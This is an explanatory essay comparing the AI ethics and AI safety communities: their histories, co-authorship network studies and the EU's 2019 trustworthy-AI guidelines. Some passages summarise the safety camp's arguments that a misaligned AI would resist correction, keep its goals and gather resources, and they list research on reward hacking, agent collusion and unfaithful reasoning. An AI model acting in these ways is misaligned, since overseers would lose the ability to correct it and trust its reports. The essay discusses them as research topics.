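# Whether the division between AI ethics and AI safety exists outside the United States and Britain

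## What the two camps are and what would count as a division

In the United States and Britain, commentators often sort people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) into two camps. Researchers and advocates in the AI ethics camp focus on bias, rights, labour and accountability for harms from AI systems in use. Those in the AI safety camp focus on keeping advanced AI under control and preventing catastrophic harm, including human extinction. The camps overlap, and many people who work on AI policy belong to neither. Still, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that tensions between the camps increasingly shape which AI risks governments, firms and researchers put first.

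The division between AI ethics and AI safety in the United States and Britain (the Anglophone split) may or may not have a counterpart in continental Europe, China, Japan, South Korea or the Global South, meaning the policy communities of Africa, Latin America and the poorer Asian countries other than China. Much depends on what counts as a division, since two groups can be separate in one respect and mixed in another.

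### The AI ethics camp

An ethics researcher typically starts from a system that already makes decisions about people, such as software that ranks job applicants and marks down women, or a welfare office's model that stops a payment and leaves the claimant with nobody to appeal to. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the writing of the two fields and found racial disparity, facial recognition and the lack of recourse (a way to contest an automated decision) almost exclusively in ethics writing. Algorithmic management at work and data collection without consent were also mostly ethics topics.

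In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe an AI ethics camp that rarely blames failures on code alone. It traces them to whole social and technical systems, which carry historical inequalities into new decisions, and asks whose interests a system's objective represents. The camp draws on critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies, the social study of how technologies come about. Its remedies include audits, regulation and design methods that give a say to the people a system affects.

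According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), both fields took shape in the mid-2010s, as organisations began to adopt AI systems. Ethics work focused on principles such as fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability. Its two main conferences, AIES (AI, ethics and society) and FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency), both began in 2018. A much-cited paper by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and others, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", criticises ever larger language models. The camp is based in university departments, research institutes such as AI Now in New York, and human rights organisations.

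### The AI safety camp

The central worry here is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning in steps. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, like King Midas, who wished for a golden touch and then could not eat. Whatever a machine's final goal, staying switched on, acquiring resources and keeping that goal unchanged will help achieve it. A system that could improve its own design might overtake human intelligence quickly. If its goal were wrong, it would have both a reason to resist correction and the ability to do so. Even without a rogue machine, somebody could cause a disaster by using AI to make a pathogen or a chemical weapon.

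The parts of this argument come from different sources. The mathematician I. J. Good described the "intelligence explosion" in 1965, Steve Omohundro wrote about the intermediate goals in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued the case at length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" then turned it into an engineering agenda of five problems: harmful side effects, reward hacking (a system scores well without doing the task), oversight of systems whose work people cannot fully check, safe exploration, and robustness when conditions change. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a critical reply from the University of Tunis, El Louadi (2025) finds that two prominent statements from 2025, "AI 2027" and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still contain the whole chain of reasoning from Good and Bostrom.

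Safety research grew up largely outside universities. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues trace its ideas to concern with existential risk and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with given resources. Those ideas spread through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the result as a separate intellectual ecosystem, free of academia's problems but perhaps lacking some of its strengths. The field has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so much of its work appears as preprints and blog posts. Its organisations include non-profits, such as the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, and teams inside the AI companies.

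The names of the two camps don't reliably describe the work they cover. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine a simple reading on which any project that aims to reduce harm from AI counts as safety research. Work on bias would then count, though safety researchers often don't talk that way. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, make a similar complaint about "ethics", since a duty to future generations is itself an ethical position. An institute's name is therefore not enough to identify its camp, and it is even less reliable when it has to be translated.

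### How the quarrel became public

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, trace the disagreement to earlier worries that misplaced fears about AI would divert resources, and cite a 2016 article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo. The disagreement did not reach a general audience until March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories, in an open letter, to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. The text that Daily Nous carried as *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) includes the question "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?"

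The letter cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, and the people who wrote it objected. One of them, Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google, told Reuters that the letter promoted priorities that suited its backers, and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). In Britain, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, warned against presenting science fiction as science and asked for attention to present problems.

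In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also called it crucial to address the harms that people already feel, which makes it hard to read the statement as a dismissal of the other camp's work. The argument still got personal, and Bristow and colleagues collected the grievances on both sides. Some ethics advocates called the safety camp a cloistered elite and traced its ideas to eugenics. Safety researchers complained that critics called their concerns a religion or a fetish and answered them with labels instead of arguments. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) records the dispute on social media, at conferences, in preprints and in public wagers between researchers.

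### What each camp charges the other with

The ethics camp's main charge, the distraction argument, is that talk of catastrophe draws attention, money and talent away from harms happening now. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a 2023 *Nature* editorial that the AI Now Institute reposted in part, argues that the image of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to race for it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. It adds that this image lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

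Swoboda and colleagues rebuilt the distraction argument premise by premise and found most of its causal links unsupported. They point out that the release of ChatGPT explains both the rush of investment and the rise in worry. Executives have also dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco, but usually by playing risks down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models, which is roughly the reverse of what we would expect if the distraction argument were right. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there are some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter, so readers may want to check the examples for themselves.

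In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Hoes and Gilardi showed participants headlines about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group saw none. The existential headlines raised belief in AI's capability for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which stayed higher than concern about existential risk on capability and likelihood throughout. In one of the three studies, people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 of a point lower out of ten after reading about catastrophe, but that result fell just short of statistical significance after correction, and the next, larger study did not reproduce it. This is decent evidence about newspaper readers. It doesn't show how a foundation with a fixed budget or a parliament with time for a single AI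 bill would respond, and the charge concerns them at least as much.

The criticism in the other direction, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, is that structural critique gives engineers little to act on, because they cannot tell from a demand for "justice" or "inclusivity" what to change in a model's architecture or training. This is a fair description of some writing but seems too strong as a verdict on the whole camp, since ethics researchers also produced datasheets and model cards (standard documents that record what a dataset contains or what a model is for), fairness metrics and audit methods. Many of them would add that the best remedy is sometimes a law or a decision not to deploy the system, and that anyone who demands code-level fixes is assuming the problem is technical.

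Bristow and colleagues trace both charges to a disagreement about probability. Safety researchers generally expect continued progress to make uncontrollable agents possible, while ethics researchers generally put the chance of this near zero for the foreseeable future. Someone who holds the second view will see funding for loss-of-control research as wasted. The camps also differ in their values, with the safety camp leaning towards the greatest good for the greatest number and the ethics camp towards the people who carry the heaviest burdens now.

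### Four tests of division

"Divided" can mean at least four things, and each calls for its own evidence.

People are separate when few of them do both kinds of work or write papers with anyone who does the other kind. Network researchers measure this with homophily, the share of ties in a network that link members of the same group, and Roytburg and Miller have applied the measure to AI conference papers. Money and venues are separate when the groups have different funders and use different conferences, journals or forums. Concerns are separate when the groups study different harms. The groups are mutually hostile when members of each go beyond criticism and treat the other's work as harmful or illegitimate, or try to discredit the people who do it.

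Two invented cases show that some of these can exist without the others. In the first, a national research institute has one team that audits welfare software for bias and another that tests whether language models help people make pathogens. One ministry pays for both, and the teams get along but never cite each other. They have separate concerns and separate people, but no hostility and no separate money. In the second, there is hostility without separate money: a university centre runs on a single grant, and half the staff say in the press that their colleagues' work on extinction is an embarrassment.

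In a small country, the same dozen experts might sit on every government panel and discuss both facial recognition and loss of control. The two concerns would still be distinct, even though the same people worked on both. Another country might have an active community working on data rights and nobody working on loss of control. It would have no hostility or rival venues, but this wouldn't show that it had overcome the division, because one of the camps would be missing. Any finding of "no division" therefore has to establish first that both kinds of work exist in the country.

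### Four modes of engagement

The tests are meant to show whether a division exists. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh instead classify how researchers behave towards the other field. They place each piece of work on two scales, one for how directly it engages with the other field's positions and one for how far it combines both fields' ideas in one framework.

Radical confrontation combines high engagement with low integration. Its practitioners try to discredit or delegitimise the other side. This can expose hidden assumptions, for example about who counts as an expert and what counts as evidence, but it can also degenerate into attacks on people's motives.

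Disengagement is low on both scales. Researchers avoid comparing the two fields or dismiss the tension as community drama. This keeps their projects moving and spares them some unpleasant arguments, but it leaves their caricatures of the other field uncorrected. The great majority of papers in both fields are disengaged in this way, so the public disputes of 2023 don't represent how most researchers behave.

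Under compartmentalized coexistence, the two sides attend the same conference or standards meeting but don't engage with each other's points. Often one side handles fairness and the other alignment. Together they can present a common position to regulators, but problems that fall between the two areas get overlooked, and researchers in one field may reinvent what the other already has.

The two authors favour critical bridging for shared research problems. This approach scores high on both scales. The communities map their disagreements openly and still build something together, such as an evaluation method or a governance proposal. The authors do not ask them to merge or to adopt one philosophy.

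The scheme must be applied with care outside the Anglophone world. A government document that treats bias and loss of control on the same page could be bridging the two subjects, or it could equally be a case of coexistence, in which separate teams drafted the two parts and the results were combined. Its writers may also never have thought of the two as rival subjects, in which case there was no gap to bridge and none of the four modes applies. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing the history of the text and of the people who wrote it.

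### Three claims about the rest of the world

People who doubt that the Anglophone split extends to other countries may be making any of three claims. The strongest is that the split is absent abroad, meaning that a country has both kinds of work but their practitioners are not separate by any of the four tests. A lack of reported conflict is weak evidence for this, especially in English-language sources, which may not cover a dispute in Korean or Portuguese.

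A more modest claim is that the split is weaker abroad. A country's two camps might have distinct concerns but no hostility, or they might share funders and some members. Showing this requires comparing the country with the United States or Britain on the same measure, since an impression that debate seems calmer in Tokyo than on Twitter is not enough evidence.

The remaining claim is that other lines of conflict matter more. This could be true even where ethics and safety are completely split, if people in the country care more about something else, perhaps foreign ownership of data or the state's power over companies. Evidence for it has to come from the disputes people actually have, and any contrast with the English-speaking countries requires checking the disputes there too. Schneier, in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, counts three camps rather than two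 and sorts them partly by vocabulary, which includes security and economics as well as safety and ethics. Bristow and colleagues list further disagreements that cut across the two camps, including whether open release of powerful models is dangerous and whether AI companies hold too much power. If the ethics and safety labels don't cover much of the argument in Washington and London, a country where they also don't cover much of it may not be an exception.

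## Measuring the division in research papers

Of the four tests, separation of people is the easiest to measure, because every scientific paper lists its authors. Roytburg and Miller used these lists to map collaboration within and between the two fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the papers' topics and how often they address the other field. Neither pair sorted its papers by country, so their figures describe English-language AI research as a whole, not the United States or Britain in particular.

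### From 102,329 papers to 4,564 authors

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025: four on machine learning, five on language processing, and three specialised ones, including AIES and FAccT. They kept the 11,831 papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords (such as "reward hacking") or 102 ethics keywords (such as "algorithmic bias"). In a trial on 225 papers, the safety list wrongly picked up 41% of the papers it should have excluded, and the ethics list 56%. They therefore had a language model read each title and abstract and remove papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442.

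Each paper's score was the number of safety keywords divided by all keyword matches. Papers that scored 1 counted as pure safety, those that scored 0 as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. Only 609 papers were mixed. Authors were labelled in the same way, based on all their papers together. The network covers the 4,564 people with at least two papers. Of these, 1,233 (27%) were pure safety, 1,003 (22%) pure ethics and 2,328 (51%) mixed.

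More than half of the repeat authors therefore have some record on both sides, which is hard to reconcile with two entirely separate communities. But the threshold for "mixed" is low. "Transparency" is on the ethics list and "AI transparency" is on the safety list, so the phrase "AI transparency" could count for both.

### What the 83% measures

Overall, 83.1% of ties join two researchers from the same field, a measure known as homophily. Of the ties that involve a safety researcher, 73.5% join two safety researchers, and the equivalent figure for ethics is 68.2%.

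The observed share of co-author ties within the same group, 0.83, is far above what chance would produce. If people chose co-authors without regard to field, the probability that two co-authors belong to the same group would be the sum of the squared group shares. Excluding mixed authors, 55.1% of authors are in safety and 44.9% are in ethics, so the probability is 0.551² + 0.449², or about 0.51. With mixed authors as a third group, it is 0.270² + 0.220² + 0.510², or about 0.38.

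Roytburg and Miller don't say how they counted ties that involve mixed authors, but some of the method can be worked out from their percentages. The overall figure is higher than both group figures because a tie across the divide enters the overall total once but counts against both groups. For each such tie, the safety figure of 73.5% implies 2.77 safety–safety ties, and the ethics figure of 68.2% implies 2.14 ethics–ethics ties. Dividing 2.77 + 2.14 by 2.77 + 2.14 + 1 gives 0.831, which is the overall figure. The same method reproduces, within rounding, the overall figures they report after removing the 100 to 400 best-connected authors. Their calculation therefore had only two groups, so the baseline for random mixing is 0.51, and the network lies about two thirds of the way from there to complete separation.

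Roytburg and Miller describe four in five collaborations as taking place between people who work exclusively in one field, which is too strong. Under the labelling rule, pure safety and pure ethics authors have written only papers of their own kind, so they can never have written one together. Yet about 17% of the ties cross the divide, so the calculation must have counted at least some mixed authors as safety or ethics authors, presumably according to which way their papers lean.

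The method probably also inflates the figure, because it labels authors using the same papers that create their ties. If two people have two papers each and wrote one of them together, they share half their record and will tend to get the same label, whatever they think of the other field. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with two kinds of randomised network (null models), one that shuffles the labels among authors and one that rewires the ties but keeps the number each author has. The observed homophily was significantly higher than in both, but both procedures break the link between papers and labels, so neither corrects for the overlap. Labelling each author from papers other than the shared one would correct for it.

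### How much depends on a few bridges

Their most striking claim, that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, is based on a table that counts authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains linking safety researchers to ethics researchers. The figure is 86.4% when the field labels are shuffled and 77.0% when the co-author ties are rewired. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the network's shape, and the boundary between the fields adds less than two percentage points.

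Roytburg and Miller also call the connection fragile, because the share of chains that run through the top 1% of authors falls from 58% to zero when they remove the 100 best-connected people. The share also falls to zero in both randomised versions, which is unsurprising because the top 1% is about 46 people.

Their figures for distance are more informative. About 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of co-authorship, against 21.5% in a network with random labels. The share is 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. Ethics researchers seem to be scattered, and some of their apparent distance from safety researchers may reflect their distance from researchers in general. At seven steps, the gap between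 the fields is no longer statistically significant.

### Which subjects the fields share

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified papers as ethics or safety by their source. The ethics half of their collection contains all 1,775 papers published at the AIES and FAccT conferences since 2018. Safety has no equivalent conference, so they drew the other 1,780 papers from an older collection of peer-reviewed work and from the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers identified by earlier surveys. If those surveys missed a safety group in Seoul or São Paulo, its papers could be included only through the older collection.

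One researcher then read the titles and abstracts and assigned each paper up to three categories of risk and of remedy. Several risks appeared in both the ethics and the safety papers: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undocumented training data, systems that fail when conditions change, and malicious use. The reasons for studying them often differ. Ethics papers on interpretability usually aim to help people hold somebody accountable after a failure, while safety papers aim to prevent the failure. Researchers in both fields also try to learn human values and build them into systems.

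Other subjects are rarely studied in both fields. Safety research accounts for almost all the work on tampering with a system's reward signal, collusion between AI agents, and models whose written reasoning doesn't reflect how they reached an answer. Research that involves the people affected by a system in its design is common in ethics and nearly absent from safety.

AI ethics and AI safety papers have grown more alike in wording over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved towards the average ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that some of the recent change may come from AI writing tools, which make scientific prose more uniform.

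Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also had a language model score nearly every paper on their two scales, engagement and integration. By those scores, 95.4% of papers are disengaged. Of the other 163, 72 show coexistence, 59 bridging and 32 radical confrontation, so open hostility appears in under 1% of the scored papers. The 95.4% is weaker evidence of a division than it seems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper gets the lowest score if it simply never mentions the other field. A paper on the internal circuits of a language model may have no reason to mention it.

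### Where the papers come from

Other researchers have counted papers by country, usually for one field at a time. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) examined 692 papers on AI bias and recorded the country of each first author. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counts AI safety articles with at least one author from a given country.

| Papers counted | United States | China | United Kingdom | Germany |
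|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI bias, all topics (Shrestha and colleagues) | 48.7% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| AI bias, general fairness methods only (Shrestha and colleagues) | 58.3% | 1.3% | 8.8% | 7.2% |
| AI safety, 2019–2024 (ETO) | 21% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| AI safety, highly cited articles only (ETO) | 30% | 16% | 6% | 5% |

The rows for bias and safety are not directly comparable. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, the Observatory uses a very broad definition of safety that includes security and related concerns, and some articles lack information on where their authors work. Still, the American share is much larger in bias research than in safety research, and China's is smaller. Countries also specialise within bias research. Chinese first authors wrote 17.2% of the papers on language models but almost none of those on general fairness.

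National totals can also be unstable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers responsible AI papers, a category that includes both fairness and safety, at six of Roytburg and Miller's twelve conferences. In its count, the United States led China by 788 papers to 322 in 2024, then trailed by 394 to 812 in 2025. The previous edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), gave 669 and 268 for 2024, so the size of the swing may be unreliable. Neither edition breaks down the topics by country, so these totals can't be used to compare the two camps.

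All these counts overrepresent work in English. ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese, and Shrestha and colleagues warn that their databases favour English and richer countries, so they cannot fully tell whether research is missing or just unrecorded. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) put the Global South's share of fairness papers at only about 5% in earlier years, with a marked rise in 2023, and raised the same doubt about databases. The bias extends to research participants. *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023) found that 84% of 128 papers from FAccT's first five years used only Western participants. FAccT supplies more than half of the ethics papers in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection.

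### Why nationality could look like a camp

National specialisation matters for the 83% figure because researchers tend to work with people from their own country. Suppose two countries have equal numbers of authors, with 80% working on safety in one and 80% on ethics in the other. Suppose also that everyone collaborates only within their own country and chooses co-authors without regard to field. Homophily would be 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68, against a baseline of 0.5, even though nobody is avoiding the other field.

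Real research is less extreme but has some of this structure. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) compared three decades of co-authorship and citation with random networks and found two diverging poles, the United States and China. Britain and Germany have integrated only with the American pole. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that most American AI safety papers have no foreign co-author, though China has been the largest foreign partner since 2017. It is unknown how much of the 83% comes from nationality. Shrestha and colleagues found only a weak-to-moderate association between country and topic (0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1), which suggests that nationality explains at most part of the homophily.

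### What a cross-national test would need

A proper test would calculate homophily separately for each country, using ties between authors who work there, and compare each result with the level expected from random mixing in that country. In a country with 90 safety authors and 10 ethics authors, random mixing would give 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. A result of 83% would therefore show almost no division there, but it would show a strong one in a country with equal camps, where random mixing would give 50%.

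The test would also have to include journals and conferences in local languages, and translating the keyword lists directly would not be enough. Roytburg and Miller's ethics list includes "trustworthy AI" and "AI governance", and the instructions for their language model exclude conventional cybersecurity from safety. In a country where the usual terms combine robustness with rights, or safety with security, those choices could produce a false division or hide a real one. Local researchers would need to define the categories and check a sample by hand, as Roytburg and Miller did for English.

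Writing a paper about safety also does not make someone a member of the safety camp. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify 55,794 papers from three machine-learning conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of these papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, but their authors increasingly come from outside the established safety community. Five of nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the project's list, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Counting papers could therefore turn up hundreds of "safety" authors in a country with no safety camp, if most of them are computer-security specialists who study how to break language models.

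Some of this work could begin now. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have published their annotated collection, and Shrestha and colleagues obtained authors' countries from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. Adding country data from OpenAlex to the collection would allow a first comparison between authors in different countries who publish in English. The comparison would miss, for example, a Brazilian researcher who writes about data rights only in Portuguese, and it would not cover funding or hostility, which require other kinds of evidence.

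## The European idea of trustworthy AI

The EU's official phrase "trustworthy AI" covers the concerns of both camps, since it means AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. The definition comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 specialists whom the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines and then policy recommendations. The Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises the text that the group presented on 8 April 2019. The group's members included people from both camps, so how they wrote the guidelines is a better test of unity than the phrase itself.

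### Three components, four principles, seven requirements

A trustworthy AI system must be lawful, ethical and robust. A lawful system complies with all the laws that apply to it, and an ethical one respects moral principles that may go further than the law. A robust system works reliably, both technically and in its social setting, since even well-meant AI can do harm by accident.

The December 2018 draft had only two components because it combined law and ethics. Smuha (2019) recounts in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that commenters objected that this confused legal duties with voluntary ones, and that a small legal task force separated them. Nathalie Smuha coordinated the group for the Commission, and her insider's account is fairly protective.

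The group drew four principles from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and international human rights law: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (people can find out how a system reaches its results and who is responsible for them). It then turned the principles into seven requirements. The last column of the table is inferred from the topics that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found in each field's papers.

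| Requirement | What it includes | Who would claim it |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights, people's own decisions, human control | Both |
| Technical robustness and safety | Resistance to attack, fallback plans, accuracy, reliability | Mainly safety |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy, data quality, access to data | Ethics |
| Transparency | Traceability, explanations, disclosure that a system is AI | Both |
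| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoiding unfair bias, accessibility, participation | Ethics |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainability, social impact, democracy | Mainly ethics |
| Accountability | Audits, reporting of harm, redress | Mainly ethics |

The list leans towards ethics, and it uses "safety" much as a product engineer would, to mean that the system withstands attack and has a fallback when something goes wrong. The human oversight requirement would appeal more to someone worried about loss of control, but an ethics researcher would count it as an ethics requirement too, because it offers a means of recourse.

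### The requirements applied to a hiring system

Suppose a company buys software that ranks job applicants and trains it on its own past decisions. The company rarely hired anyone over fifty, so the software gives older applicants low scores. An EU directive of 2000 already prohibits age discrimination in employment, so the system may fail the lawfulness requirement before anyone considers its ethics.

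An ethics researcher would compare scores across age groups and check whether disabled applicants can use the application form. They would also ask whether the old records are a fair sample and whether the company may reuse those people's CVs. Applicants should know that software ranked them. A rejected applicant should be able to get an explanation and contest the result, and an outsider should be able to audit the system. A wider social question is what happens to older workers if every large employer in a region buys the same product.

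A safety researcher would try to break the software, for instance by hiding flattering keywords in a CV in white text. They would also test whether it stays accurate when the job market changes, and check what the company does if the system fails on a busy day. Another risk is that the recruiter approves every ranking without reading it. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) included a rule that people who use an AI system at work may depart from the system's recommendations.

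Some of these demands conflict. The company cannot measure age bias without data on age, which it might prefer not to hold for privacy reasons. A model that recruiters can explain may also rank applicants less accurately. The group asked developers to document such trade-offs, and not to go ahead with a system in that form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists.

The two researchers could divide up the tests on this list with little argument, except perhaps about which to pay for. But the camps differ most on the risk of AI escaping human control, and the example doesn't raise it because nobody expects that of hiring software. The expert group did have to address that risk.

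### Who wrote the guidelines

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who funds AI safety research, was a member of the group. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which Tallinn co-founded, reported that two more of its people had advised the group. Other members included the philosophers Thomas Metzinger of the University of Mainz and Luciano Floridi, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum, and representatives of consumer and civil rights organisations.

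Industry had the largest share of seats. Klöver and Fanta, who interviewed members for their April 2019 article *No red lines*, counted 23 people from companies such as Google, Nokia and IBM, and 26 with trade associations included, exactly half of the 52 members. The European Parliament hosts Metzinger's slides for a March 2019 talk, which list 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, with only four philosophers among them. These figures add up to 52, so Metzinger must have put the trade associations in a category other than companies, probably civil society.

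Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC complained to Klöver and Fanta that the group was too dominated by industry. It had no academic expert on data protection. The software company SAP was in effect represented three times, by an employee, by the trade association Digitaleurope, and by the group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

### The red lines

The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to propose red lines, meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out. After several workshops, their list included autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that hide that they are AI.

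*EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a note by the law firm Freshfields, says that an earlier leaked draft had a section called "Red Lines" listing applications that should not happen on EU territory. The draft that the group published in December 2018 had "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger and Pachl told Klöver and Fanta that industry members had pushed for the change, and Pachl named the head of Digitaleurope, who declined to comment.

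The topics remained in the final guidelines, and Smuha mentions covert AI, the tracking of individuals and autonomous weapons among the critical concerns listed there. The final text also treats some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, so Metzinger's complaint that it contains no non-negotiable principles is slightly overstated. Dropping the red lines still weakened the guidelines, since a company can read a "concern" as something to manage rather than something it must not do.

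This dispute doesn't match the division between AI ethics and AI safety in the United States and Britain. The list mostly covered ethics subjects such as surveillance, discrimination and deception. One of its two drafters worked for a company. The opposition came from industry, not from people who wanted to discuss human extinction.

### The long-term section

The draft of December 2018 also had a short section on potential longer-term concerns. Its three examples were artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents (systems that make their own moral judgements and act on them), and artificial general intelligence (AGI) that repeatedly improves itself without supervision. The High-Level Expert Group on AI conceded that the probability might be very low, but argued that the harm could be very high and that this justified spending money to reduce the uncertainty. In a footnote, it warned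 that a self-improving AGI might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had built those values in carefully. This is the safety camp's central argument, and it appeared in draft EU guidelines more than four years before the pause letter.

The members could not agree on the section and called it "highly controversial" in the draft. The public consultation didn't help, because the comments were as divided as the group. No other subject caused as much discussion, Smuha writes, and the members were still debating it in the last hour of their last meeting. Most members accepted that long-term risks should be assessed, but they disagreed about whether AGI and artificial moral agents counted as such risks.

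Klöver and Fanta report that Dignum and Floridi threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. By their account, the section then disappeared and only a footnote remained. According to the footnote, some members thought that strong AI, artificial consciousness or superintelligence could be long-term risks, while many others considered this unrealistic. The only evidence for the threat is this one article, whose main source, Metzinger, had lost the argument. Smuha doesn't mention the threat, though her account confirms that the dispute was bitter.

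Metzinger had allies outside the group. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2019) recalls in a blog post, *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, that he and Metzinger worked together on passages that were left out of the final version.

### One table, or an early split

The group arguably brought the two sides together. A safety funder, consumer advocates and ethicists worked under one mandate, with one budget, for nine months. Any member could write a dissenting opinion, but nobody did. The group divided its two working groups by document, with one writing the guidelines and the other the policy recommendations, rather than into ethics and safety. Smuha describes the members gradually finding a shared language, which they needed because even "bias" means different things to a computer scientist and an ethicist.

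The unanimity is limited evidence of agreement, because the rules called for consensus and the members agreed to the document as a whole, not to every sentence in it. One footnote records that some members believe one thing and many others the opposite, which allowed both groups to sign without agreeing on the point. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's terms, the outcome on AGI was coexistence rather than bridging.

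The case for an early split rests on the threat to withdraw. If the report is right, two prominent ethics scholars were willing to leave an EU project because it took loss of control seriously. Their side's reason was that such scenarios were unrealistic. Bristow and colleagues later found that the same disagreement about probability was behind the dispute in the English-speaking world.

Metzinger's position, however, makes it hard to separate the two camps. He fought both for bans on citizen scoring and facial recognition and for a section on superintelligence, and saw the loss of both as a single defeat. His long-term worries also differed somewhat from the safety camp's. One of the three examples in the draft concerned machines that might suffer, a worry about what people could do to AI. Smuha also observed that disagreements about AGI often did not follow the lines between stakeholder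 groups.

On the four tests, the group shows separate concerns and at least one episode of hostility, but no separation of people, money or venue. The more organised conflict was between industry and nearly everyone who wanted firm limits. Some of the evidence also has British connections. Britain was still a member state in 2019, Tallinn's research centre was in Cambridge, and Floridi was then a professor at Oxford. Some of the dispute over AGI may therefore have been the English-speaking world's split carried over to Brussels.

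### Whether a machine can be trustworthy

Metzinger also attacked the central term, trustworthy AI. In an April 2019 op-ed, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted under the title *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called it "conceptual nonsense". He argued that only people can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, and that a dishonest company or government that gets hold of good, robust AI will behave badly more effectively.

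Critics of the December draft had made a similar point, and the group answered it in the final text by applying the phrase to the whole arrangement around a system, including the people who develop, deploy and use it. On this reading, the dishonest company fails the definition however good its software is. But the guidelines relied on a voluntary checklist, which a dishonest company would fill in itself.

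Ferrario (2026) gives a more philosophical reply in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, building on the philosopher Katherine Hawley's account of trust. For Hawley, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. In Ferrario's version for AI, a system is worthy of trust if it upholds a set of commitments tied to its intended use, such as accuracy or the absence of bias, each recorded in a document that others can check. The hiring software would stop being trustworthy if, say, the gap between older and younger applicants drifted outside the stated limits.

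This gives the word a precise meaning that an auditor could use. It doesn't fully answer Metzinger, because the commitment was made by the software's makers, not the software, and they are to blame if the gap widens. "Trustworthy" therefore works tolerably well as a label for a product with reliable people behind it, unless it leads anyone to hold the product responsible.

### The charge of ethics washing

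Metzinger's other objection was political. His slides define ethics washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. The op-ed described talk of trustworthy AI as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy".

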